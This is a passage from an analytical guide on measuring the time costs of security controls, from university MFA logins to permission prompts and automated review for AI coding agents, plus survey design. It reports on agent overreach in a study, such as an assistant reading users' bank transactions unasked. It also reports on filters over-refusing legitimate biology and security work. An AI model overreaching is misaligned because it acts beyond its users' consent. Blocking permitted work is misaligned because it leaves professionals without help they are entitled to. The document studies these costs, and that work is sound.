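The estimates were 0.161 for b and 0.092 for c, so 1% more app logins in a week went with about 0.16% more time away in the first year and 0.25% more in the second. The coefficient for failures rose from 0.10 to 0.14. The text-message coefficients were much smaller. The one for time away rose from 0.027 to 0.042, a statistically significant increase. The one for failures rose from 0.022 to 0.027, which was not statistically significant.

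This is stronger evidence of an effect on failures than the simple averages are. The evidence of an effect on time away is weaker, because its coefficient grew by about the same factor, nearly 1.6, for app and text logins. The researchers also report that people who logged in mostly during office hours, probably staff, had much more trouble adjusting. But their time-away coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.30, which is nearly the same proportional increase as the rise from 0.14 to 0.22 for people who seldom logged in during those hours.

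The analysis also has a technical weakness. The researchers added 0.001 to every count because zero has no logarithm. On that scale, going from no app logins in a week to one is as big a step as going from one to a thousand. The coefficients may therefore largely reflect whether somebody used the app at all that week. The researchers report that neither adding a slightly larger number nor changing the 90-second limit made a difference.

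The study covers one university, and users weren't randomly assigned to the app or text messages, so a selection effect is possible. An earlier version, *Measuring user costs of enterprise multifactor authentication policies*, named elapsed time as one of two main costs. The final paper replaces it with failures and explains in a footnote that elapsed time hardly changed. Dropping elapsed time is defensible because it misses so much of the login, but the decision depended on the result, and readers can judge it only because the researchers still reported the 3.5 and 4.2 seconds.

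### The slowest five percent

UC Irvine's logs are better suited to timing. They record when the server accepts a password and when the user answers the phone request, so subtracting the timestamps gives the time in between. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) did this for Duo, a widely used two-factor service, with nine months of logs from 2,559 users. They paired each accepted password with the approval that immediately followed it. Over half of the raw entries had no username and could not be paired, but 16,851 pairs remained.

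The mean was 9.29 seconds and the median 6.89. The researchers then removed the slowest 5%, everything over 24.71 seconds, which lowered the mean to 7.82 and the median to 6.67. They report the trimmed mean as the average to limit the influence of outliers.

That figure is the wrong one for estimating total time, because the removed logins averaged about 37 seconds each and made up 20% of all the time in the sample. Some of those users were probably looking for their phones, which is part of the friction. Trimming makes more sense when a request can stay open all night, but these requests expired after a minute.

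Both means exclude the 1,624 expired requests (3.7 for every 100 accepted passwords) because the researchers timed only successful logins. Counting each expired request as 60 seconds would raise the untrimmed mean from 9.29 to about 11 seconds. An analyst could therefore report 7, 8, 9 or 11 seconds from the same logs by using the median, the trimmed mean, the untrimmed mean or the untrimmed mean with expired requests included.

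Almost all the users were students, mostly in computing, who may be quicker than typical office workers. The logs also can't separate the time a person took from delays in the phone or network.

### Rates per login and per person

In the Irvine logs, 4.35% of login attempts with a correct password failed at the Duo step. But 25 of the 57 people who answered a survey (43.86%) said they had at some point been unable to log in because of Duo. Someone defending or attacking the system could quote whichever figure suited their case.

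Most of the difference arises because one figure is a share of logins and the other is a share of people. The logs contain about 17 attempts per user. If every attempt had an independent 4.35% chance of failing, the share of users with at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9565¹⁷, or about 53%. The actual share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the same people. The survey can only roughly check this estimate, because respondents also used Duo for other university systems and only 57 of the 800 people invited took part, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 57%.

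A per-person rate means little unless the period is stated, because the rate rises the longer a study runs. At Tulsa, about 2.5% of users were locked out in an average week, meaning they failed repeatedly and then went more than 12 hours without another attempt. Over three semesters, 36% of users had at least one such lockout.

Averages also don't show how unevenly failures are distributed. The mean failure rate among Tulsa's users was 8%, but the worst-affected tenth failed more than 20% of the time and the least-affected tenth only 0.4%. At both universities in the study by Reynolds and colleagues, more than one in seven users had errors over 20% of the time. When a few people experience most of the friction, helping them may be more efficient than loosening the control for everyone. Hastings and colleagues recommend this approach and point out that logs can be used to identify those people.

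### How long a failure lasts

Reynolds and colleagues measured recovery time, from the first failure to the next success, whereas Tulsa's time away runs only to the next attempt. If a person fails at 9:00, fails again at 9:10 and gets in at 9:30, recovery time is 30 minutes, but time away averages 15 minutes over the two gaps. Most errors took about a minute to resolve. But for the worst-affected 20% of users, the typical failure wasn't followed by a successful login until at least the next day. Nights and weekends inflate this figure, as they do time away.

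Logs can also understate recovery time. One Illinois user wrote to the help desk about two failed attempts followed by a successful one, and added, "But I have forgotten why I was going to the wiki." The log would show a quick recovery, even though the user had lost track of the task.

The researchers also estimated how long second checks take each year when nothing goes wrong. They multiplied the number of checks by timings from other studies, such as 11.8 seconds for approving a phone notification, and got about 23 minutes per user at Illinois and 16 at Berkeley. The Irvine timings suggest that 11.8 seconds is somewhat high for experienced users.

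The number of events depends heavily on other settings, as the two universities show. Berkeley let users skip the second check for 30 days on a remembered device, which eliminated 70% of the checks. Illinois had no such option, yet Berkeley's users spent only about a third less time on checks than Illinois's. Berkeley's web services logged users out after 15 to 30 minutes of inactivity, while sessions at Illinois lasted 8 to 12 hours. Anyone who used Illinois as the baseline would have greatly underestimated how much time remembering devices saves.

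### Where "23 minutes to refocus" comes from

Login records show when people get back into a system, but not when they regain their concentration. The popular figure of over 23 minutes to fully regain focus after an interruption seems to provide the missing measurement. A summary of a *Forbes* article on UC Irvine's website credits the finding to Gloria Mark, a researcher at the university.

In *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), researchers followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers for about three days each and timed their activities to the second. The researchers noted when people left work unfinished and when they returned to it. People resumed 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. In between, they worked on an average of 2.26 other things.

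The 23-minute figure comes from a sample of 36 people. They resumed 81.9% of interrupted work the same day, taking an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to it and working on about two other things first. Mark gave the figure in an interview with Gallup and again in slides titled *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008).

The 23 minutes include the interruption itself and whatever people did before returning, much of which was presumably useful. They also include interruptions that people started themselves, which made up 44% of the total. In the 2005 study the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the mean. This suggests that a few long absences raised the average and most returns were quicker than 23 minutes.

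The figure is especially unsuitable for permission prompts because they usually take seconds. Mark told Gallup that people should be able to reorient themselves after an interruption of less than two minutes. In the earlier example of 40 prompts a week, each developer would lose 20 minutes if recovery took 30 seconds per prompt, but 15.5 hours if it took 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Ten prompts in one hour would require almost four hours of recovery.

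In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered a batch of emails with and without interruptions by phone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves, people took about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. Interrupted people made no more errors and wrote slightly shorter messages, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. The researchers think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. The result shows that strain can increase even when measured time doesn't. Answering simple emails is a poor stand-in for debugging, so developers may still lose time recovering from prompts.

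Measuring recovery directly is better than borrowing a figure for it. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged people's activity in application windows, along with incoming email and message alerts, to study how they suspend and resume work. An employer could similarly measure the time from when a developer answers a prompt to their first action in the window they had been using. Subtracting the usual time for switching windows without a prompt would give a rough estimate of the delay the prompt adds. This estimate would not include slower thinking after the developer returns.

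### Which measures to report together

Each of these measures can mislead when someone reports it alone. The table pairs them with the figures that make a selective account harder.

| Measure | Report it with |
|---|---|
| Median handling time | The untrimmed mean, the 95th percentile and the number of requests that expired |
| Failure rate per event | The share of people with at least one failure in a stated period, and the rate for the worst-affected tenth |
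| Time to the next attempt | The time to the next success, and the usual gap when nothing has failed |
| Events per person per week | The settings that affect the number, such as session length and remembered approvals |
| Change after a new control | The change among people whom the control didn't affect, both in absolute terms and in proportion |

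## What prompt counts, approval rates and false-block rates show

The figures quoted most often about controls on AI tools are the number of permission prompts, the share of prompts people approve, and the share of harmless actions the control blocks. Systems can count all three automatically, which makes them easy to publish. None measures time, so each needs more information before it can support a claim about friction.

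### Fewer prompts, but not much less time

The number of prompts depends heavily on the tool's design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares coding agents on the same 112 small tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. A script acted as the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The researchers counted how often each agent needed the user to act before it could continue.

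| Agent | User interactions per task | Agent's tool calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.4 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 1.1 | 96% |
| Gemini | 2.2 | 2.9 | 75% |

Codex first tried each command in a sandbox and asked for permission only when the sandbox blocked it. It then ran the command again, which took the agent's time instead of the user's. Gemini asked most often and finished the fewest tasks, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to files outside the project. Its prompt count doesn't include the work that this policy blocked.

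Reducing the number of prompts may not save much time either. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's recent bank transactions.

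One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

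| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Compared with approving every action, writing rules cut prompts by 39% but intervention time by only 9%. The adjusted difference in time was −12.9 seconds (95% confidence interval −46.3 to 20.6), so the data are compatible with anything from a 46-second saving to a 21-second increase, including no difference.

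The paper's appendix helps explain why the saving was so small. The rules group spent 3,414.6 seconds on 381 prompts, or about 98 seconds per person and 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.9 seconds per prompt for people who approved every action. The remaining prompts may have been harder, since none of the five actions that ran automatically was in a sensitive category. The rules group presumably spent the other 31 seconds per person writing the rules. An analyst who multiplied the 7.1 avoided prompts by 7.9 seconds would have predicted a saving of 56 seconds, about four times the actual saving of 13.

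Setup happens only once, so Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use. If the rules lasted for ten identical days, setup would take about 3 seconds a day and the saving would be about 41 seconds a day. This assumes that people never revise their rules and don't get faster at answering prompts with practice. The single-day estimate is also very uncertain, and extending it to ten days doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

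The rules also gave less protection. The rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Their "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, which the prompt count doesn't capture.

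The rules group's effort ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, even though the rules group blocked the least overreach.

Part of the sample was not randomly assigned. The first round of recruitment left only 16 usable participants in the rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. They make up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the earlier participants. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action. Yan reports no such check for intervention time.

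The experiment also compared designs that differed in several ways, so it can't show how much of the result came from letting people write their own rules. Nobody's real money or data was at stake.

### Two ways to reach a 97% approval rate

In the group that saw every action, participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Their overall approval rate was about 73% because seven of the 18 actions were overreaching. If only one action in 100 had been overreaching and participants had approved each type at the same rate, they would have approved about 93.6% overall. An approval rate therefore depends on what the agent asks to do as well as on how carefully people answer.

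Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reviewing them.

Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, 30 of which are for dangerous commands that a well-informed reader would deny. The careful developer denies those 30. The careless one denies 30 at random and stops only about one dangerous command. Both have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare how many dangerous commands each one stops, which requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic had this information in a test with paid reviewers because it had planted some dangerous commands.

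Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do engage with some requests. But people can object to a plan for reasons other than safety. A developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library, a reason that wouldn't apply to a command that lists files.

Someone who reads a prompt carefully before approving it may be no better informed than someone who approves it immediately, because the prompt can leave out the important information. Among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt was one of the causes. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

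Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's higher figure could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that different commands now trigger prompts. Suppose the careful developer tells the system to stop asking about 500 of the harmless commands. The developer still denies 30 of the remaining 500 prompts, so the approval rate falls from 97% to 94%. The developer's judgment hasn't changed, and there are half as many prompts to answer.

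An approval rate also doesn't measure how long people spend on prompts. People could approve 97% of 1,000 prompts whether they spent 2 seconds on each (33 minutes in total) or 20 seconds (more than five and a half hours).

### Prompts that never appear

An approval rate counts only the prompts that people see, so it leaves out the decisions they make in advance by writing rules. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share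 of active users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As with login failures, the share of people who have ever done something can be far higher than the rate per session, because a single click months ago is enough to count a user in the 62%. Only a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

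Developers can turn prompts off for reasons other than friction. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer who lets an agent run freely on a disposable machine may have reasonably decided that nothing there needs protecting.

Removing prompts doesn't necessarily remove the time spent on supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. A log of prompts doesn't record the time spent watching, and the approval rate leaves out objections that users make by interrupting.

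### How developers say they decide

The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer could approve fifty file searches with little scrutiny, examine one deletion carefully and still have a very high approval rate.

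Familiarity, by contrast, makes people less careful. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. If so, people in a two-week trial of a new control would probably spend more time on each prompt, and answer more carefully, than they would after a year of using it.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figures for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so the 64% doesn't mean that most developers approve most types of action without close review.

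Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The researchers suggest that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although this difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

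Approving without close review doesn't mean that supervision feels easy. In the same survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents reported both. Someone who wanted to show that supervision is light could report only the 83%.

Like the survey by Salerno and colleagues, this one used self-reports from a non-random sample. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. That was probably sensible, but it may have excluded impatient people who answered honestly, and they may also be the ones who approve prompts fastest.

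### From 8.5% to 0.4%

Automated review replaces most prompts with a different source of friction, the false block. In the system that Anthropic describes, file searches and edits inside the project proceed without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a reviewing model, which works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. In the second, it reconsiders whatever it flagged, this time reasoning through the decision.

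Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for its own employees. The first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. If nearly all 10,000 were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 and the second cleared all but about 40. The cleared actions used extra computing power and were briefly delayed. Quoting 8.5% as the false-block rate would make false blocks look about 21 times as common as they were. But the second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. In a separate set of 52 actions that had overstepped what users wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

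A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but agents take a lot of actions. If it applies to each harmless action under review, the expected number of false blocks in 200 such actions is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. The chance of at least one, if the blocks are independent, is

> 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If 0.4% of reviewed actions are falsely blocked, a developer whose agent takes 200 reviewed actions a day would see at least one false block on slightly more than half of all days. A developer who complains of "constant" blocks and a vendor who calls them rare may therefore be describing the same system.

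The same arithmetic applies to Gusto, the customer where Anthropic says about 10% of sessions include a block. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's blocks could therefore all be mistakes if its sessions are about that long, or mostly correct if its false-block rate is much lower than Anthropic's.

The percentage also depends on which actions are in the denominator. If the agent took 1,000 actions and 200 needed review, the same 0.8 false blocks would be 0.4% of reviewed actions but 0.08% of all actions. Two products' rates are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

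False blocks are unlikely to be independent. An agent that needs an unfamiliar internal server may run into the same block several times in one task. If false blocks always came in groups of four, 200 actions would still produce 0.8 false blocks on average, but the chance of seeing any would fall to about 18%. The same number of false blocks would be concentrated among fewer developers. Clustering also affects how often the system reaches its limit of three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent, the chance that any three particular actions would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million, so a harmless task that reaches this limit has probably run into the same obstacle repeatedly.

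The time lost to a false block depends on whether the agent's retry succeeds. Suppose a developer's agent has four false blocks a week. The agent gets past nine in ten by retrying while the developer does something else, and each of the rest takes ten minutes of the developer's time. The average loss is 4 minutes a week. An employer would learn more from timing the blocks that the agent can't get past than from measuring the false-block rate more precisely.

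The test may also make the system look better than it would at another company. By default, the reviewing model trusts only the project's own code repository, so a customer that hasn't finished listing its trusted servers and storage could have many more false blocks than employees at Anthropic, which built the system.

### Who bears the false blocks

False blocks can be as unevenly distributed as login failures. Suppose 10,000 people each send an AI model 100 requests, for a million in total. The control wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, or 0.1%. But all 1,000 blocked requests came from 50 toxicologists, who make up 0.5% of users and sent 5,000 requests in total. Their false-block rate is 20%. If each block wastes ten minutes, the average user loses one minute, while each toxicologist loses three hours and 20 minutes.

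Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that these screened each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. When a filter flagged a request, the system either refused it or passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately set the filters to catch some requests that were probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch.

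Biologists were among those most affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it changed the filter, and in its tests this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The reduction was mainly in health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research. Toxicologists might therefore have seen no improvement despite the 85% reduction.

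Users lose less when a weaker model answers than when their request is refused. The friction cost is whatever the user loses by getting the weaker answer, which may be nothing for a simple question and a great deal for a hard one. It also depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that the alternative to broad filters was to delay the release by weeks or months. Biologists lost nothing at first compared with that delay, because they would have had only the older models anyway, but compared with an unfiltered Fable 5 they lost access to the better model for most of their work.

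Security professionals have a similar problem, but many of their blocked requests don't count as errors. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, among the activities it intends to block on Fable 5, though it acknowledges that such activities are part of security professionals' daily work. A filter that stops an authorized test is working as designed, so a false-positive rate based on the designers' intentions would leave the case out, and could be zero even if the filter made the model useless to the whole profession. An employer estimating friction should include these blocks, because the tester was doing legitimate work and had to stop.

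Anthropic also does regard some blocks as mistakes. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quotes a complaint that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Months later, Anthropic was still telling users to expect frequent switches to a weaker model in security work.

Complaints like these show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people with no trouble rarely write about it. Benchmarks count refusals, but only on requests that someone has chosen. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports how six freely available filters handled 40 legitimate biology tasks. Llama Guard 4, the best of them at separating harmful from legitimate tasks, refused 22 of the 40. Qwen3Guard refused 14, and two others refused 11 each. The most frequently refused tasks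 named a recognizable disease or hazard. Five of the six filters refused one that involved a mouse model of multiple sclerosis.

Those 22 refusals suggest that false blocks are concentrated even within biology. Someone who studies *Salmonella* may have far more requests wrongly blocked than a colleague whose work never mentions a disease. The refusals don't mean that a biologist using Llama Guard 4 would have 55% of a week's requests refused, because many of those requests would be about emails and spreadsheets.

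The same protection can sometimes be achieved with less friction. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found large differences in how models refuse biology requests, and concluded that a model can become safer without refusing more legitimate ones. An employer that compares a strict filter only with no filter could miss another filter that offers the same protection with fewer false blocks.

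Professionals can sometimes get a control loosened by proving who they are. Anthropic runs a verification program for security work with three levels of access, but individuals such as independent researchers can apply only for the first. The program lists several of the company's models as covered, but not Fable. The time spent applying and any work lost while waiting for a decision both belong under setup in the cost formula. If users have fewer false blocks once verified, an analyst who starts measuring after approval will miss the period when friction was highest.

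Some blocks are invisible to the people they affect, as Fable 5's safeguards on research into advanced AI models initially were. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff and would make them visible. A researcher who gets a worse answer without knowing why may spend an hour rewriting the question, and neither a survey about refusals nor a count of complaints would link that hour to the control.

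People who have the most trouble may also stop using the tool. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a bioengineer describes using frontier AI as a "daily experience" of frustration. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a scientist was seriously considering canceling a subscription after more than a year of refusals. If all 50 toxicologists in the earlier example left, the measured false-block rate would fall from 0.1% to zero. An employer can catch this by calculating the rate separately for each kind of work and asking people who stopped using the tool why they did.

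## Writing survey questions that do not decide the answer

An analyst usually has to ask developers whether a prompt made them lose concentration, take a longer route or give up on a task. Few people track the minutes a control takes from them, so most estimate on the spot and look for clues in the question itself. Small changes in wording can therefore change the results a lot.

### Agreeing with either statement

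Many workplace surveys give people a statement and ask whether they agree. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this format in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a second group, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame. The groups differed only by chance, and the two percentages add up to 117, so roughly 17% of people or more would have agreed with whichever statement they saw. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals.

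Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, attributes much of this agreement bias to the fact that agreeing takes less effort than thinking a statement through, so people who are tired or bored tend to agree. In ten studies that Krosnick and colleagues reviewed, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Without the bias, the two figures would be about the same.

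A bias of that size could decide an argument about prompts. If 55% of developers agree that "permission prompts slow me down", the delivery team can report that prompts slow down a majority of them. But if the security department asks whether "permission prompts do not slow me down", 55% might agree with that too.

A common remedy for people's tendency to agree with statements is to word half of them in the opposite direction. This balances the average, but a person who agrees with everything then scores in the middle of the scale, where the analyst can't tell them apart from someone with a moderate opinion. Asking about the thing itself works better, for example "How much time did prompts take?", with answers from "none" to "a great deal". Saris, Revilla, Krosnick and Shaeffer compared agree/disagree statements with direct questions in experiments within the European Social Survey, in *Comparing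 Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010). They found that answers to the direct questions were of higher quality, meaning that they reflected people's actual opinions more and measurement error less.

Agree/disagree items can also be ambiguous. A developer who disagrees that "prompts take a moderate amount of my time" may mean that the prompts take hardly any time or that they take hours.

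### Scales with no room for harm

Some positively worded items have no answer that clearly means harm. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and productivity. They point out that someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or become less productive. An analyst who counts all disagreement as "no benefit" will miss any harm the tool did.

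The review also compared 167 productivity results by how researchers obtained them. Of the 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of the 77 based on objective measures, 55% were positive and 14% negative. Harm was never the most common answer in the 37 results reported as shares of respondents. Wording probably explains only part of the difference between the perceived and objective results, which mostly come from different studies of different tasks. Wittig and colleagues call their comparison exploratory.

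The same problem affects questions about controls, in the other direction. Someone who works faster with the prompts than under the old rule, which required a colleague's signature, can't report that if the survey asks "How much do the prompts slow you down?" and only offers answers from "slightly" to "extremely".

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, given to the company's own staff, measures productivity gains from Claude more finely than losses. Of the eight answers to its productivity question, one is getting less done than before, one is no significant change, and six are gains, from 0–20% up to more than 100%. An employee who gets 5% less done and one who gets 60% less done have to choose the same answer, so an analyst can estimate the average gain but not the average loss. Other questions are balanced. For each kind of task, people can report that Claude increases or decreases the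 time they spend, and those who report an increase can explain why.

DORA's *Survey Questions* contains a better version of the productivity item. For its 2025 report, DORA, a research program on software delivery, asked how AI had affected people's productivity over the last three months. The seven answers run from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased", with "no impact" in the middle. But DORA's friction item is one-sided, because it asks only how much friction hindered people's work, with answers from "none at all" to "a great deal". Researchers can use it to track whether friction is rising or falling, but not to attribute friction to a particular control, because DORA's definition of friction includes any unnecessary manual work or unexpected obstacle.

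### Answer ranges as hints

People also take cues from the answer options. In *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack asked 132 German adults how much television they watched a day. Half saw a low set of ranges, from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other half saw a high set, from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Of those given the low ranges, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of those given the high ranges.

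The respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves near it. On a later question, people who had seen the low ranges also rated television as more important in their leisure time, presumably because their own answer was close to the top of the list.

Suppose a survey asks developers how much time they lose to prompts each week, and the choices are "under 2 hours", "2–4", "4–6", "6–8" and "over 8". A developer who loses 20 minutes has to pick the lowest choice, which makes them look unusually lucky. If the choices run from "under 5 minutes" to "over an hour", the same developer is in the middle. With the first set of choices, an analyst who uses the midpoint of each range would also count the 20 minutes as an hour.

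The simplest fix is to ask for a number of minutes and leave a blank. People will round to 10, 30 or 60, but they won't copy the analyst's guess.

### Earlier questions and hidden assumptions

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, apparently because refusing would then have looked unfair. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect had shrunk as opinions changed, but the gap was still 20 points (55% versus 75%).

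Developers may give a higher estimate of lost time if they have just been asked about the most annoying prompt they have ever seen, and a lower one if they have just been asked whether a prompt ever stopped the agent from deleting something important. Time estimates should therefore come early, before any question that brings a particular good or bad event to mind.

A question can also contain a claim that nobody has established. For *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car journey. She asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, and asked the other half about its speed without mentioning a barn. The film contained no barn, but a week later 17% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the second.

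Loftus also describes interviews with 40 people about headaches. When asked whether they got headaches "frequently" and, if so, how often, people reported an average of 2.2 a week. When the question used "occasionally" instead, the average was 0.7. The sample is small, but the question is very similar to asking people how often prompts interrupt them.

"How much time do you lose to prompts?" assumes that there were prompts and that the time was a loss. An analyst can remove the first assumption by asking first whether any prompts appeared, and the second by writing "spend on" instead of "lose to".

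Even verbs that seem to be exact opposites can give different results. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. A company that asks developers whether it should "forbid" agents from running commands without approval may therefore find less support for the control than one that asks whether it should "allow" them to.

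### Guessing what the sponsor wants

Survey respondents often try to work out what a survey is for, and some give the answer they think its sponsor would like. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth developed a way to bound the size of this effect in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that the researchers expected a low one. If people's unprompted guesses about the researchers' wishes influence them less than an open hint does, the undistorted answer lies between the two groups' averages.

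The researchers tried this with about 19,000 online participants on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. On average, the two groups' responses differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers told participants that a high or low response would be a favor to them, the gap was about 0.6. If developers' estimates of daily time spent on prompts had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, these gaps would be about 2 and 9 minutes.

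The smaller figure is reassuring for an anonymous survey by strangers, but less so for a survey by a developer's own employer. The participants had little reason to care what the researchers thought, while a developer may know which manager chose the control. Anthropic's staff survey asks for the respondent's name first. Names let an analyst match answers to logs, but an identification number held by someone outside the management line would also allow this.

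Developers may also have a stake in the survey's result. If the invitation reads "Help us decide whether to remove permission prompts", anyone who dislikes prompts has a reason to report a large loss. De Quidt and colleagues' method doesn't cover this problem, because it measures people's willingness to please the researcher. A neutral invitation, such as "We are studying how people work with coding agents", helps with both problems, although staff may guess the purpose from the questions.

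### Three times faster, but not three times as valuable

An even-handed question can still measure the wrong quantity. From February to April 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI tools. The group included software engineers, academics, PhD students, other researchers, founders and managers. The median estimate was that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how the value question was worded.

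The speed question is about how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with copies of you who had no AI, how many would it have to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

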